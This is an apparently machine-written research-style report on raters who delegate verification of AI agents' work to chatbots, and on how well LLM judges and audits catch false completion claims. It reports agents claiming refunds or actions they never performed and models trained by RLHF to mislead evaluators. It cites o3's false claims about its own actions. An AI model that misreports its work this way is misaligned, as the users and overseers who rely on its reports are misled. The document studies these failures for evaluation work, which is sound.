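# Raters who delegate verification to language models, and what this does to catching false completion claims

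## Completion claims, human raters and quality audits

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, for example to search a database, edit a file or click a button. It reads the result of each call before choosing the next. When it stops, it writes a final report telling the user what it did. Some final reports describe work that the agent never did. To catch these false claims, developers pay people to judge agents' work, and they use these raters' verdicts to train and evaluate new models. Many raters work remotely on their own computers, where they can easily open a chatbot. If a rater pastes the agent's report into a chatbot and submits its answer as the verdict, a language model has done the checking that the developer believes a person did.

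### A refund that never happened

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an online shop in which an agent uses fifteen tools to serve customers. Seven of the tools write to the shop's database, for instance to register a return. The customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls.

In an invented case from a shop of this kind, a customer wants to return a desk lamp and get $48 refunded. The agent looks up the customer's account, opens the order, opens the lamp's product page, and writes, "Your return is complete, and I have refunded $48 to your card." All three calls only read data. A return requires another call, with the order number, the item and the payment method, which would have changed the order's status from "delivered" to "return requested". The agent did not make that call, so the customer is waiting for money that nobody has sent. *From Confident Closing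 to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes the same failure at an airline, where an agent announced a $686 refund that the database had no record of.

The sentence about the lamp is an overclaim, meaning a statement in the final report that contradicts the record of the agent's actions or the state the agent left behind. When the false statement is that the task is done, as it is here, the overclaim is a false completion claim. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly narrower test, which requires the evidence against the statement to be in the agent's own context. The test requires no guess about intent and does not depend on whether the task succeeded. An agent that reads thirty of forty files, finds the one serious bug and reports that it read all forty has overclaimed, even if its work is useful.

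The label "false success" applies to a whole task, when the task failed and the agent reported it as completed. An honest failure is a failed task that the agent reports as failed or unfinished ("I can't issue this refund, it needs manual approval"). The two can have identical tool calls. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of fifty honest failures as confident announcements of success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. A reader who sees only the closing message has no way to check whether it is true.

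The record also may not match the final state. Suppose the agent had made the return call, the tool had answered "success", and the database had then dropped the change. The record would support the refund claim, and only checking the order itself would show that the claim was false. A program that does this is called a state check; in τ-bench, it compares the final database with the one that a correct agent would have left. State checks take few resources to run, but somebody has to write one for each task. Sun, Cheng and colleagues point out in *OSReward* (2026) that the hand-written ones cover only a handful of curated tasks, so for all other tasks somebody has to read the record.

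### Why the verdict matters

Developers use raters' verdicts to train their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters pass the lamp refund, the reward model learns to score a confident sentence about a refund highly whether or not the first model made the return call, and writing that sentence takes much less work than making the refund.

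Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect on question answering and programming. Their evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text and ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, the evaluators approved more outputs (by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up), while correctness barely changed. In one of the question-answering set-ups, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The size of the effect may not carry over to agents, because the models were small by today's standards (seven billion parameters) and the evaluators judged answers and programs rather than records of tool calls. Smyth and colleagues suspect a similar pressure behind overclaiming, because a report with an admitted gap may get a lower rating than one that claims completeness. They did not test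 this, but they cite OpenAI's own account of its o3 model, in which the company traced the model's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts.

### Checking by hand

A careful rater of the lamp item opens the customer's request, the final report and the full record of messages, tool calls and tool outputs in order, which researchers often call a trajectory. The rater picks out the statements that can be true or false (the return is registered, $48 has gone to the card) and looks for the call that would have made each one true. If there is such a call, the rater also checks its arguments and the tool's reply. Here there is none, and establishing that takes longer than finding a matching call would, because the rater has to read the whole record. If the rating interface gives access to the database, the rater also opens the order and finds it still marked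 as delivered.

Sun and colleagues required their annotators to go through every screenshot, thought and action of agents operating computers and phones before judging a run. The annotators also had to fail any answer that the agent had not obtained or verified through the environment, even if the answer was correct.

Reading at this level is slow. Sun and colleagues spent roughly 800 human hours on 1,019 trajectories, about 47 minutes each, shared among three annotators and sometimes senior reviewers. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, report about 20 minutes per customer-service trajectory and 30 per coding trajectory, but their annotators only had to check steps a model had already flagged. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers of industrial workflows took 8 to 12 minutes, also with a model's evaluation attached. *AgentHorizon* (2026) reports 1.70 hours per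 task for a first review of desktop recordings and another 1.20 for a second stage, though the recordings showed people rather than agents. The lamp item has three calls and is far shorter than any of these.

### Handing the check to a chatbot

By comparison, one call to an LLM judge (a language model that someone openly prompts to grade outputs) took Advani about four seconds. Pay gives raters a reason to save that time. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) note in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* that pay per task rewards haste, and that vendors who bill by the hour may still set productivity quotas for their workers.

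Delegation is a rater's use of a language model, the helper, to reach the verdict the rater was paid to reach, usually without telling anyone. What the helper can catch depends largely on what the rater pastes into it. If it receives only the customer's request and the sentence "I have refunded $48 to your card", it has no evidence against the claim and can judge only by the wording. If it also receives the three read calls, it could notice that nothing wrote to the database. Most of the evidence on whether helpers do notice comes from studies of LLM judges.

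Raters can hand over very different amounts of the work:

- *Polishing.* The rater reads the record, finds no return call and fails the agent, then asks a chatbot to tidy the English of the written rationale. The verdict is the rater's own, so strictly this is not delegation, but software that looks for machine-written text may flag it all the same.
- *Asking for evidence.* The rater asks the helper to list every call that changed the database, and decides from the list. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) did something close to this in the open: a DeepSeek model supplied factual summaries of what agents had done, without judgments, and annotators had to ground their labels in the original trajectory. A summary that leaves out a call can still mislead.
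- *Asking for a verdict, then judging.* The rater reads the helper's opinion first and the record second. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels with supporting evidence, and two people then reviewed the complete trajectory and settled every label. The danger at this degree is over-reliance, which means following the helper's wrong verdict where the rater alone would have done better.
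- *Copying.* The rater submits what the helper answered and never opens the record.

One person can switch between these approaches from item to item. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) model this as a "naive strategy", in which a crowdworker answers honestly with some probability and otherwise guesses or copies a language model's answer. They consider this more common on crowdwork platforms than elaborate cheating.

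### Three audits and what they assume

Developers know that raters cut corners, and they had audits for it well before chatbots. Three are common.

A gold item is a task whose answer the developer already knows. The developer mixes unmarked gold items with ordinary ones and scores each rater on them. The lamp refund would be a good gold item because a state check supplies the answer. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from earlier work that the number of gold items should be about the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, so a rater who gives 400 verdicts would see 20. The audit works only if raters cannot recognise gold items or warn each other about them, but workers do flag them when the pool is small and items repeat. A good score must also reflect the rater's own ability and care. If a rater pastes every item into a chatbot, including the gold ones, the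 score measures the chatbot's performance instead.

The second audit measures how often raters agree when several of them judge the same item. The developer usually computes this with a statistic that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance). Pisupati and colleagues had all three of their annotators label the same 15 trajectories, found an alpha of 0.78, and gave each remaining trajectory to a single annotator.

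Agreement among raters points to the truth only if they make their mistakes independently. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) includes this condition in its definition of reliable workers, whose errors must be independent of one another. Suppose each of three raters has a 30% chance of wrongly passing the lamp refund. If their errors are independent, all three pass it 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. If all three copy the same answer from one helper, which also has a 30% chance of wrongly passing it, they all pass it 30% of the time, and they always agree, whether the helper is right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues call such answers cheap signals. In their model, a worker's careful judgment is related to a cheap signal only through the true answer, whereas two cheap signals can match for other reasons, such as the models that produced them being trained on similar data.

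*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which is about raters under strain, makes the related point that testing a reward model on data from the affected raters cannot reveal a bias they all share. Honest raters often disagree on hard material. In *LongRCA Bench*, pairs of annotators agreed on the role responsible for a failure in 66.1% of cases and on the exact step in 40.3%. Very high agreement on hard items is therefore ambiguous, and a developer would want to know what causes it.

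In a second review, another person checks the first rater's work. In *TRACER* (2026), a dedicated quality reviewer checked random samples of ten annotators' work for consistency. Sun and colleagues treated a unanimous verdict from their three annotators as final and sent every trajectory on which the annotators disagreed to two senior reviewers, who decided it together. Such reviews depend on the reviewer going back to the record and judging it independently of the first rater's answer and of any language model that rater used. When only disagreement triggers a review, an error that all the raters share never reaches the reviewer.

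### Measuring what gets caught

Suppose that 100 final reports claim completion and 20 of the claims are false. A rater who flags 15 of the 20 false claims and 8 of the 80 true ones has a catch rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Both rates are necessary to judge a rater. One who passes every report is right about 80 of them but catches no false claims, and one who flags every report has a catch rate of 100% but is useless because they also flag every true claim. Studies name these quantities differently. Wen and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of wrong outputs that people accept, so the rise they report from 41.0% to 65.1% means that the catch rate for wrong answers fell from 59.0% to 34.9%.

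Many detectors give a score instead of a yes or no, so the two rates depend on the threshold for flagging. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds as the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a detector gives two false claims suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three true claims 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The false claim scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a false and a true claim (the exception is 0.4, which is below 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that guesses gets 0.5, a perfect one gets 1, and a figure below 0.5 means that the detector ranks pairs in the wrong order more often than not. The same measure works for detectors of delegation, with raters who delegated as the positive cases.

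No single experiment appears to have followed a false completion claim from the agent to the rater, to the language model the rater consults, and then to an audit, so the effect of delegation has to be worked out from separate evidence on each step. It depends first on how many raters use chatbots, and then on how well a language model catches a false completion claim when asked to check one. If the model tends to miss the agent's own mistakes, its verdict is less reliable than its average accuracy suggests. A rater who reads that verdict before deciding may correct some of its errors or accept them. The remaining questions are which of the three audits would still catch the errors that get past the rater, and whether a developer can detect delegation from work logs and written rationales, or from the ratings alone when a rater submits nothing else.

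## How many crowdworkers use chatbots for their tasks

Nobody appears to have measured how many people who rate AI agents use a chatbot to do the checking. The available figures come from crowdworkers who wrote summaries or answered surveys, and range from 8% to 84% depending on the platform, the task and how researchers checked for chatbot use. Journalists have established that some professional raters of AI output use chatbots against the rules, but not how many.

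### Summaries on Mechanical Turk

The first estimate dates from June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) posted a job on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. The job paid workers one dollar to condense the abstract of a medical paper to about 100 words. The researchers chose this task because it is laborious for a person and easy for a chatbot. They collected 48 summaries from 44 workers and kept 46 after removing duplicates.

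To find the machine-written summaries, they trained a classifier on human and synthetic examples. The human examples were the original abstracts and 128 summaries that MTurk workers had written for a 2019 study. They generated 320 synthetic summaries by giving ChatGPT the same instructions as the workers. The classifier was right on 99% of the held-out test examples. GPTZero, a commercial detector, recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries as synthetic.

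The classifier gives each text a probability of being synthetic. The researchers flagged 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) with a threshold of 50%, and 15 (33%) with a threshold of 98%, which produced the widely quoted range of 33–46%. They used keystroke data only afterwards, as a check, although the paper's abstract attributes the range to a combination of text classification and keystroke data.

For that check, the task page recorded typing and pasting. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. Workers pasted text while writing another 13, but these summaries shared less than a tenth of their text with the original abstract, so the pasted text had probably come from somewhere else. The classifier flagged ten of those. Both results support the classifier, but the sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval around the 46% estimate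 runs from 31% to 61%.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave the same job to 168 workers on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants, without mentioning language models. Counting every summary that the classifier rated more than 50% likely to involve a language model gave an estimate of 33.3%. Averaging the classifier's probabilities, after adjusting them to be more realistic, gave 35.2%.

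Their third method corrected the count for the classifier's known errors. Suppose that a classifier wrongly flags a share *a* of human texts and misses a share *b* of synthetic ones. If the true share of synthetic texts is *p*, the share it flags is

*q* = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*,

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

A classifier might wrongly flag 5% of human texts and miss 10% of synthetic ones. If it flags 30% of a batch, the corrected estimate of the synthetic share is 0.25 / 0.85, or about 29%, so the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If it flags 8%, the corrected estimate is 0.03 / 0.85, or 3.5%, and most of the flagged texts are human. Low estimates are therefore much more sensitive to false flags than high ones.

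The correction raised the estimate for the Prolific data from 33.3% to 35.4%, which implies that the classifier missed more synthetic summaries than it wrongly flagged. But the error rates came from the training data, where the synthetic texts were unedited output from two OpenAI models. The classifier might more often miss text from workers who reworded the chatbot's answer or used another company's model, and the correction would not account for that.

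The classifier's labels were again consistent with the workers' copying behaviour. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries where workers had copied text and 9% of those where they had not.

### Trying to prevent it

Later that July, the same team ran an experiment on Prolific with 720 workers in nine groups. One third of the workers got no request to avoid chatbots. Another third were asked indirectly, through an instruction to summarise the abstract "in your own words". The rest were told directly not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, and warned that the researchers would be monitoring. Within each third, some workers saw the abstract as ordinary text, some saw it as an image, and some worked on a page that blocked copying and pasting. The table gives the classifier's estimate of chatbot use in each group.

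| | Ordinary text | Text as an image | Copy and paste blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Directly asking workers not to use chatbots and showing them the text as an image cut use from 27.6% to 15.9%, and blocking copy and paste worked equally well. An indirect request had no clear effect on its own. Even under the strictest conditions, about one worker in six still seems to have used a chatbot.

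Veselovsky and colleagues measured use in two other ways. They asked the workers afterwards whether they had used a chatbot, promising that the answer would not affect pay or standing. They also looked for two signs that a worker had almost certainly used one. The first was a set of blank lines that ChatGPT's web page added when a user copied an answer in a certain way. The second was finishing faster than a person could by reading 400 words a minute and typing 80. In the group with no request and no hurdle, the classifier estimated use at 27.6%, while 15.8% of the workers admitted it and 10.9% showed one of the two signs, so the highest estimate was two and a half times the lowest.

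Across all nine groups, 31 workers showed one of the signs, but only 11 of them admitted using a language model. Another 31 workers admitted it although neither the signs nor the classifier had identified them. A developer who only asks raters whether they use chatbots should expect the reported share to be well below the true share.

The synthetic summaries did better on the study's measure of quality, keeping 40.1% of the keywords that carried the abstracts' essential information, against 31.2% for the human ones. The direct request lowered keyword retention by 6.2% even among summaries classified as human. Synthetic summaries were also more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of shared wording between two summaries of the same abstract, while human ones scored 27.1%. Workers who delegate may therefore look more competent than their colleagues and agree with one another more often, which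 makes them hard to spot for a client who judges only the product.

Workers who said they often used ChatGPT in daily life were 18.7% more likely to use it for the job, and younger workers used it somewhat more than older ones. Both findings suggest that use would rise as chatbots became ordinary tools. The team expected their figures to become outdated quickly. By the time *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) appeared in a journal in February 2025, chatbots could read images, which made the image hurdle mostly ineffective.

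### Figures from 2025

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) is the most direct comparison of platforms. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and MTurk, with US participants whose earlier work had an approval rate above 98%. They flagged participants as suspected language model users if they had copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, had pasted something for every open question, or admitted using a language model. They flagged 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on MTurk.

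With samples of this size, 8% is four people. The gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance, but organised groups may account for part of the MTurk figure. About 41% of MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. Screening workers by approval rate, a common method, did not keep chatbot users out.

A larger study supports the low figure for Prolific. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* draws on keystrokes recorded from 928 participants between May and July 2025. The researchers flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed far fewer keys than the answer needed, then checked those participants' keystrokes against their answers by hand. About 9% had submitted text they could not have typed, despite measures to deter this. Some of it may have come from other people rather than chatbots. These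 participants outperformed the honest ones by up to 1.5 standard deviations, but their questionnaire answers were less consistent.

The two Prolific results, a third of workers in 2023 and a tenth in 2025, do not establish that chatbot use fell, because the tasks and detection methods differed. Writing a short opinion about drones is less work than condensing a medical abstract, so workers had less to gain from a chatbot. The 2023 experiment had also shown that two detection methods can give very different results for the same workers. Xu and Malkin cite other surveys with higher figures, including one in which 34% of participants said they had used a language model. In another, up to 45% copied or pasted text, which is an upper bound on chatbot use because people copy for other reasons. Xu and Malkin did not test CloudResearch, another recruitment platform, and note that use there could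 differ.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers who had crowdsourced free text said they had seen machine-written responses. Among those with more than five years' experience, the share was 60%. These figures count researchers who noticed such responses, so they cannot be converted into a share of workers. The higher figure for experienced researchers suggests that some of the others had missed them.

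Attempts to prevent chatbot use also had mixed results in 2025. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants to agree not to use AI, the number they flagged fell from four of 50 to none, which could be chance. On MTurk, where they blocked copying and pasting, they estimate that at least 27.5% of workers still used a language model, and 29.4% gave worthless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies.

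Software can now also complete the entire task. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three web-browsing agents on a survey of their own. When simply told to fill it out, Perplexity's agent completed the survey in all ten attempts, Claude in five and Gemini in none. When the survey included a request to answer without AI, Claude refused in all 30 attempts, while Perplexity completed seven of 30. A similar notice on the rating page may therefore stop some agents even if the rater ignores it.

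### Professional raters of AI output

The people who rate model outputs for AI companies are often contractors with relevant expertise, and no study has measured chatbot use among them. The best recent evidence is journalistic. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Two said contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. One claimed that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

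Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule. One internal document also bars the people who check other contractors' work from using AI to review work or write comments, including the grammar checker Grammarly and AI translation. The need for this rule suggests that a second review does not guarantee that a human has read the work.

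None of this gives a rate. "Tons" among thousands could mean 1% or 20%, and dismissals include only the people who were caught. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays interviews from New Scientist, quotes an AI trainer under the name Alice who says the practice is very widespread and only the most careless get caught. Her claim is weak evidence of how common it is, since people who break a rule have reason to think everybody does.

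Another trainer in the same account, Carol, comes closest to the kind of delegation this report covers. She began by asking a language model to check her work for mistakes against the project's guidelines, because she was terrified of losing her income. After that, she said, it became easier to pass everything through the model. She came to delegate much of the work itself without deciding to cheat at any one point, and she now uses one model to invent scenarios and a second to produce the files that go with them.

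### From writing summaries to checking agents

Nearly all of these figures are based on text that workers submitted, so they may not carry over to raters who click a verdict. A rater who pastes an agent's log into a chatbot, reads that a claimed refund never happened and clicks "fail" has delegated the verdict but submitted no chatbot text. The detection rules in the 2025 studies would mostly miss this rater, and a text classifier would have nothing to classify. The same studies also count people who only used a chatbot to polish their English. The figures could therefore be too low or too high as estimates of how many raters delegate verification, and the studies provide no way to separate the two errors.

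Crowdworkers may also be more tempted to use a chatbot for written answers than for multiple-choice questions. Xu and Malkin included a multiple-choice question to test whether participants had understood a passage. Three current chatbots answered it correctly, but only 67.4% of the suspected chatbot users did, compared with 90.9% of the other participants. Xu and Malkin suspect that these people used a chatbot for the open questions and clicked through the others carelessly themselves. A rater who only has to mark pass or fail may likewise guess. One AI trainer told Cox that they either chose between outputs at random or deliberately picked the worst. When the developer also requires a written rationale, justifying a guess takes effort, so a chatbot that supplies both the verdict and the reasons becomes much more attractive.

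Other features of agent rating also favour delegation. The log is usually text already, the instructions can go into a prompt unchanged, and reading a long trajectory can take most of an hour. In these respects it resembles the summarising job that Veselovsky and colleagues picked because a chatbot had such an advantage at it. Length alone may matter less than expected. Xu and Malkin flagged 2% of Prolific participants in a ten-minute version of their survey and 8% in the five-minute version, a difference that could be due to chance. But even ten minutes is short compared with the time needed to read a long trajectory, and Xu and Malkin expect that very long surveys would tempt even well-meaning people.

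Confidentiality gives some raters a reason not to use chatbots. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, which can contain sensitive personal information. Pasting such a conversation into an outside chatbot would disclose it to another company, a more serious breach than breaking a rule about working methods. This deterrent is probably weaker for agent logs from a simulated shop, where the customers are invented. It disappears if the developer provides an approved chatbot inside the rating tool.

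Monitoring makes raters who use chatbots more likely to be caught. A trainer whom HuffPost Greece calls Bob broke the rules by using AI before his employer promoted him to catch others doing the same. His company took screenshots at random moments, and he found folders with incriminating names and chatbots open in other tabs. Outsource Accelerator, a trade publication, also mentions time-tracking software intended to keep contractors from using AI to critique AI. Neither measure covers a second device, so a rater can photograph the screen with a phone and have a chatbot read the image.

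Expert raters may use chatbots less than anonymous crowdworkers do, since they have more to lose and may need less help. But the person doing the work may not be the expert the company screened. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* documents a black market in accounts for data-work platforms, including Outlier, CrowdGen and Prolific. Someone who buys an account to do work beyond their training has an obvious reason to use a chatbot.

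Screened and monitored raters probably delegate less than the workers on MTurk in 2025, but the evidence does not justify assuming that almost none do. For planning, the 8 to 9% found on Prolific is a reasonable low estimate, and the one third found there in 2023, on a task closer to reading a log, is a reasonable high one. The difference matters a great deal to a developer who takes the majority verdict of three raters. If raters delegate independently, at least two will have done so on about 2% of items at a rate of 9%, about 26% at a rate of one third, and 93% at MTurk's rate of 84%.

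## How well language models catch false completion claims

If a rater submits a language model's answer unchanged, the verdict is only as reliable as the model. The best evidence of how reliable models are comes from studies that compare LLM judges' answers with a known outcome. Judges that had to say whether an agent had completed a whole task did little better than chance at telling false successes from real ones, while those that checked one narrow requirement at a time usually agreed with people. A rater in a hurry will probably ask the model about the whole task.

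### Finding false successes in bulk

In the most direct test, Advani collected 9,876 full agent trajectories from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agents were built on eight families of models and served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The benchmark's own state check had marked 1,730 of these trajectories as failures.

Advani sorted the failures by searching each closing message for phrases that claimed completion, such as "successfully" or "has been", and for admissions and hand-offs, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". The 616 failures that matched only the claims counted as false successes, and the 753 that matched only the admissions and hand-offs counted as honest failures. The remaining 361 matched both or neither. A human check of 200 labelled failures confirmed 91.5% of the labels.

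The "false success" label covers more than false completion claims. The state check fails a task if anything in the final database is wrong. An agent that cancelled a booking against the airline's policy and truthfully reported the cancellation could therefore count as a false success. A judge that passed this agent would have missed a failed task, but not a false claim.

False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks, 47% in the shop tasks and only 3% in the telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also check and change the state of the system, which may discourage false claims or expose them early. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because telecom had only 15 false successes and the domains differ in other ways. The share also varied by agent, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose reasoning text tended to contain arguments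 that an action should have worked rather than checks of whether it had. Across all 9,876 trajectories, about one in 16 was a false success.

A second set of data avoids the problem of wording. In AppWorld, agents write code to operate simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping, and some finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Of 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, 1,425 (75.8%) claimed success. This figure covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two wrote "success" whenever they finished. The models were also old (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder), so the figure is a poor guide to how often current agents make false claims.

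### Asking whether the task is done

Advani then gave about 295 of the τ²-bench trajectories to five judges. Roughly a third were false successes, a third true successes and a third honest failures. Each judge assessed whether the agent had completed the customer's task and gave a confidence in its verdict. Advani converted these into a suspicion score, so "completed" with a confidence of 0.9 became a suspicion of 0.1.

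The simplest prompt contained the whole record and the question, much like what a rater would send after pasting a log into a chatbot. Other prompts left out the closing message, left out everything the agent had written except its tool calls, added a checklist of things to verify, or added an instruction to go through the record turn by turn. Three judges also received the benchmark's task specification, including the actions a correct agent would take. The table gives the AUROC for telling false successes from true ones.

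| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| No closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| Tool calls only | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| Specification added | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | not tested | not tested |

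No AUROC exceeds 0.65. For a detector that answers only yes or no, the AUROC is (1 + *c* − *f*) / 2, where *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The best whole-record result, 0.576, corresponds roughly to a catch rate 15 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. A rater who copied verdicts of this quality and wrongly flagged 10% of true claims would catch about 25% of the false ones.

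With around 100 trajectories of each kind, a result near 0.60 has a margin of error of about 0.08 either way. Most results in the table are compatible with guessing, and the differences between prompts are too small to recommend one over another. Warning the judge in the prompt about agents claiming completion without acting did not raise any result above 0.65.

The specification seems to have helped less than one would expect. Advani compares Sonnet's 0.632 with its best result of 0.640 and concludes that the judges had enough information but failed to use it. The closer comparison is with the whole-record prompt, which differs only in lacking the specification. With the specification, Sonnet improved from 0.576 to 0.632 and GPT-4o from 0.488 to 0.529, but Llama did not improve. The extra information may have helped a little, but Sonnet was still far from a usable check.

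The judges may also have had less evidence than the description suggests. Advani cut every tool result to 300 characters when converting trajectories into text for a set of trained detectors, but does not say whether the judges read the shortened results too.

### What judges mistake for completion

Advani's explanation is that judges treat a confident closing message as evidence that the work is done. GPT-4o, Sonnet and Llama scored assertively worded trajectories 0.27 to 0.36 lower on suspicion than trajectories in which the agent admitted failure, whatever the actual outcome. This gap alone does not prove that the wording caused it, because an agent that gives up has usually also made different tool calls.

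The honest failures that GPT-4o rewrote as confident announcements are a cleaner test, because only the closing message changed. As judges, GPT-4o and Sonnet each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 (24%) because of the confident wording alone. Each kept its verdict on the rest, presumably because of something else in the record.

In AppWorld, the judges received only a list of the agent's calls, with no closing message. Advani concludes that they treated a long and varied list as a sign of completion even if every call only read data. GPT-4o's AUROC rose from 0.394 to 0.537 when the prompt explained that such calls cannot complete a task that requires a change. Sonnet's fell from 0.368 with the list alone to 0.274 when the prompt also included the task and the same explanation.

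These numbers are weaker evidence about catching false claims than they look. The AppWorld sample had 100 false successes, 100 honest failures and no completed tasks, so a judge that correctly marked all 200 as failed with equal confidence would have scored 0.5. The length explanation also fits only some of the tasks. On the easiest ones, honest failures averaged 37 calls and false successes 23, so a judge that trusted long lists of calls would have been more suspicious of the false successes.

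Judges make similar mistakes with screenshots. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes judges that accepted failed runs because the screen resembled the target screen, the agent had done part of the task, or the judge overlooked a condition such as "cheapest". It also describes judges that rejected successful runs because the change, such as a deleted database entry, left no visible trace. A rater who gives a helper only the last screenshot risks both errors.

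### Honest failures look worse

Advani also tested whether the judges could tell false successes from honest failures. Across all 25 combinations of judge and prompt, the AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30. This means that in 70% to 82% of pairs, the judge rated the agent that admitted failing as more suspicious than the one that falsely claimed success.

Suppose two agents handle the desk lamp return from the start of this report, and neither makes the return call. One admits that it can't issue the refund, and the other says it has issued it. A rater who copies a judge's verdicts will very likely fail the honest agent and may well pass the other. Training on those verdicts would then favour the false report.

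Advani's description of these judges as anti-correlated with the truth is too strong. Both agents failed, so a perfect judge of completion would be equally suspicious of both and score about 0.5. The judges are right to mark the honest failure as a failure. The harm comes from their leniency towards the false claim, which leaves the honest agent worse off in comparison.

Wording cannot be the only cue, because the range of 0.18 to 0.30 includes results from prompts that hid the agent's closing message or everything it wrote except its tool calls. Honest failures probably also leave a record that looks less finished.

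The question put to the judges may be part of the problem. Advani's prompts asked whether the agent had completed the task, not whether its report was true. If an agent fails and says so, its report is true even though the task is incomplete. GPT-5 did better when asked about the report. Given definitions of false success and honest failure, it agreed with the human labels on 83.5% of 200 trajectories. All 200 were failures, though, so GPT-5 did not have to determine whether an agent had succeeded. Developers who want raters to reward honesty should ask about completion and accuracy separately. Otherwise, a rater who copies a model's verdict has nowhere to record that the agent told the truth.

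### Word counts do better

The text contained enough information to spot many false successes. Advani trained simple classifiers on labelled examples to recognise false success from counts of words and word pairs, with rarer ones weighted more heavily. On tasks absent from the training data, the classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the best judge. They also ran about 3,300 times faster.

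Advani illustrates the difference with a developer who can review only the most suspicious 10% of trajectories. One of the classifiers would catch 72% of false successes this way, and the best judge 13%. Half of the trajectories the classifier flagged were false successes, as were 58% of those the judge flagged. Given these rates, false successes must have made up about 7% of the classifier's test data and about 45% of the judge's, so the two results are not directly comparable. When 45% of trajectories are false successes, flagging a tenth of them can catch at most 22% of the false successes.

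On data with 7% false successes, the judge would catch about 16% of them, and only about 11% of its flags would be correct. The classifier therefore still does better, and its lead in flag accuracy is larger than in Advani's figures. But the 72% is probably too high for new tasks. The classifier's catch rates imply an AUROC of about 0.9, which is closer to its result when training and test data shared tasks (0.94) than when the test tasks were unseen (0.83).

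The labels may also have made the classifiers' task easier, because false successes had to contain a phrase claiming completion, whereas Advani did not select true successes for their wording. This cannot account for most of the result, since the AUROC was still 0.924 without the closing message, compared with 0.932 for the full text.

A classifier of this kind does not verify claims, and it performs worse outside the domain it was trained on. One trained on the airline domain and tested on the shop domain, or the reverse, scored between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the simplest classifier back to about 0.79 to 0.83. All fifty rewritten closing messages made false claims, but the classifier rated only ten of them as more likely false than not. It is mainly useful for helping a developer choose which trajectories to read carefully.

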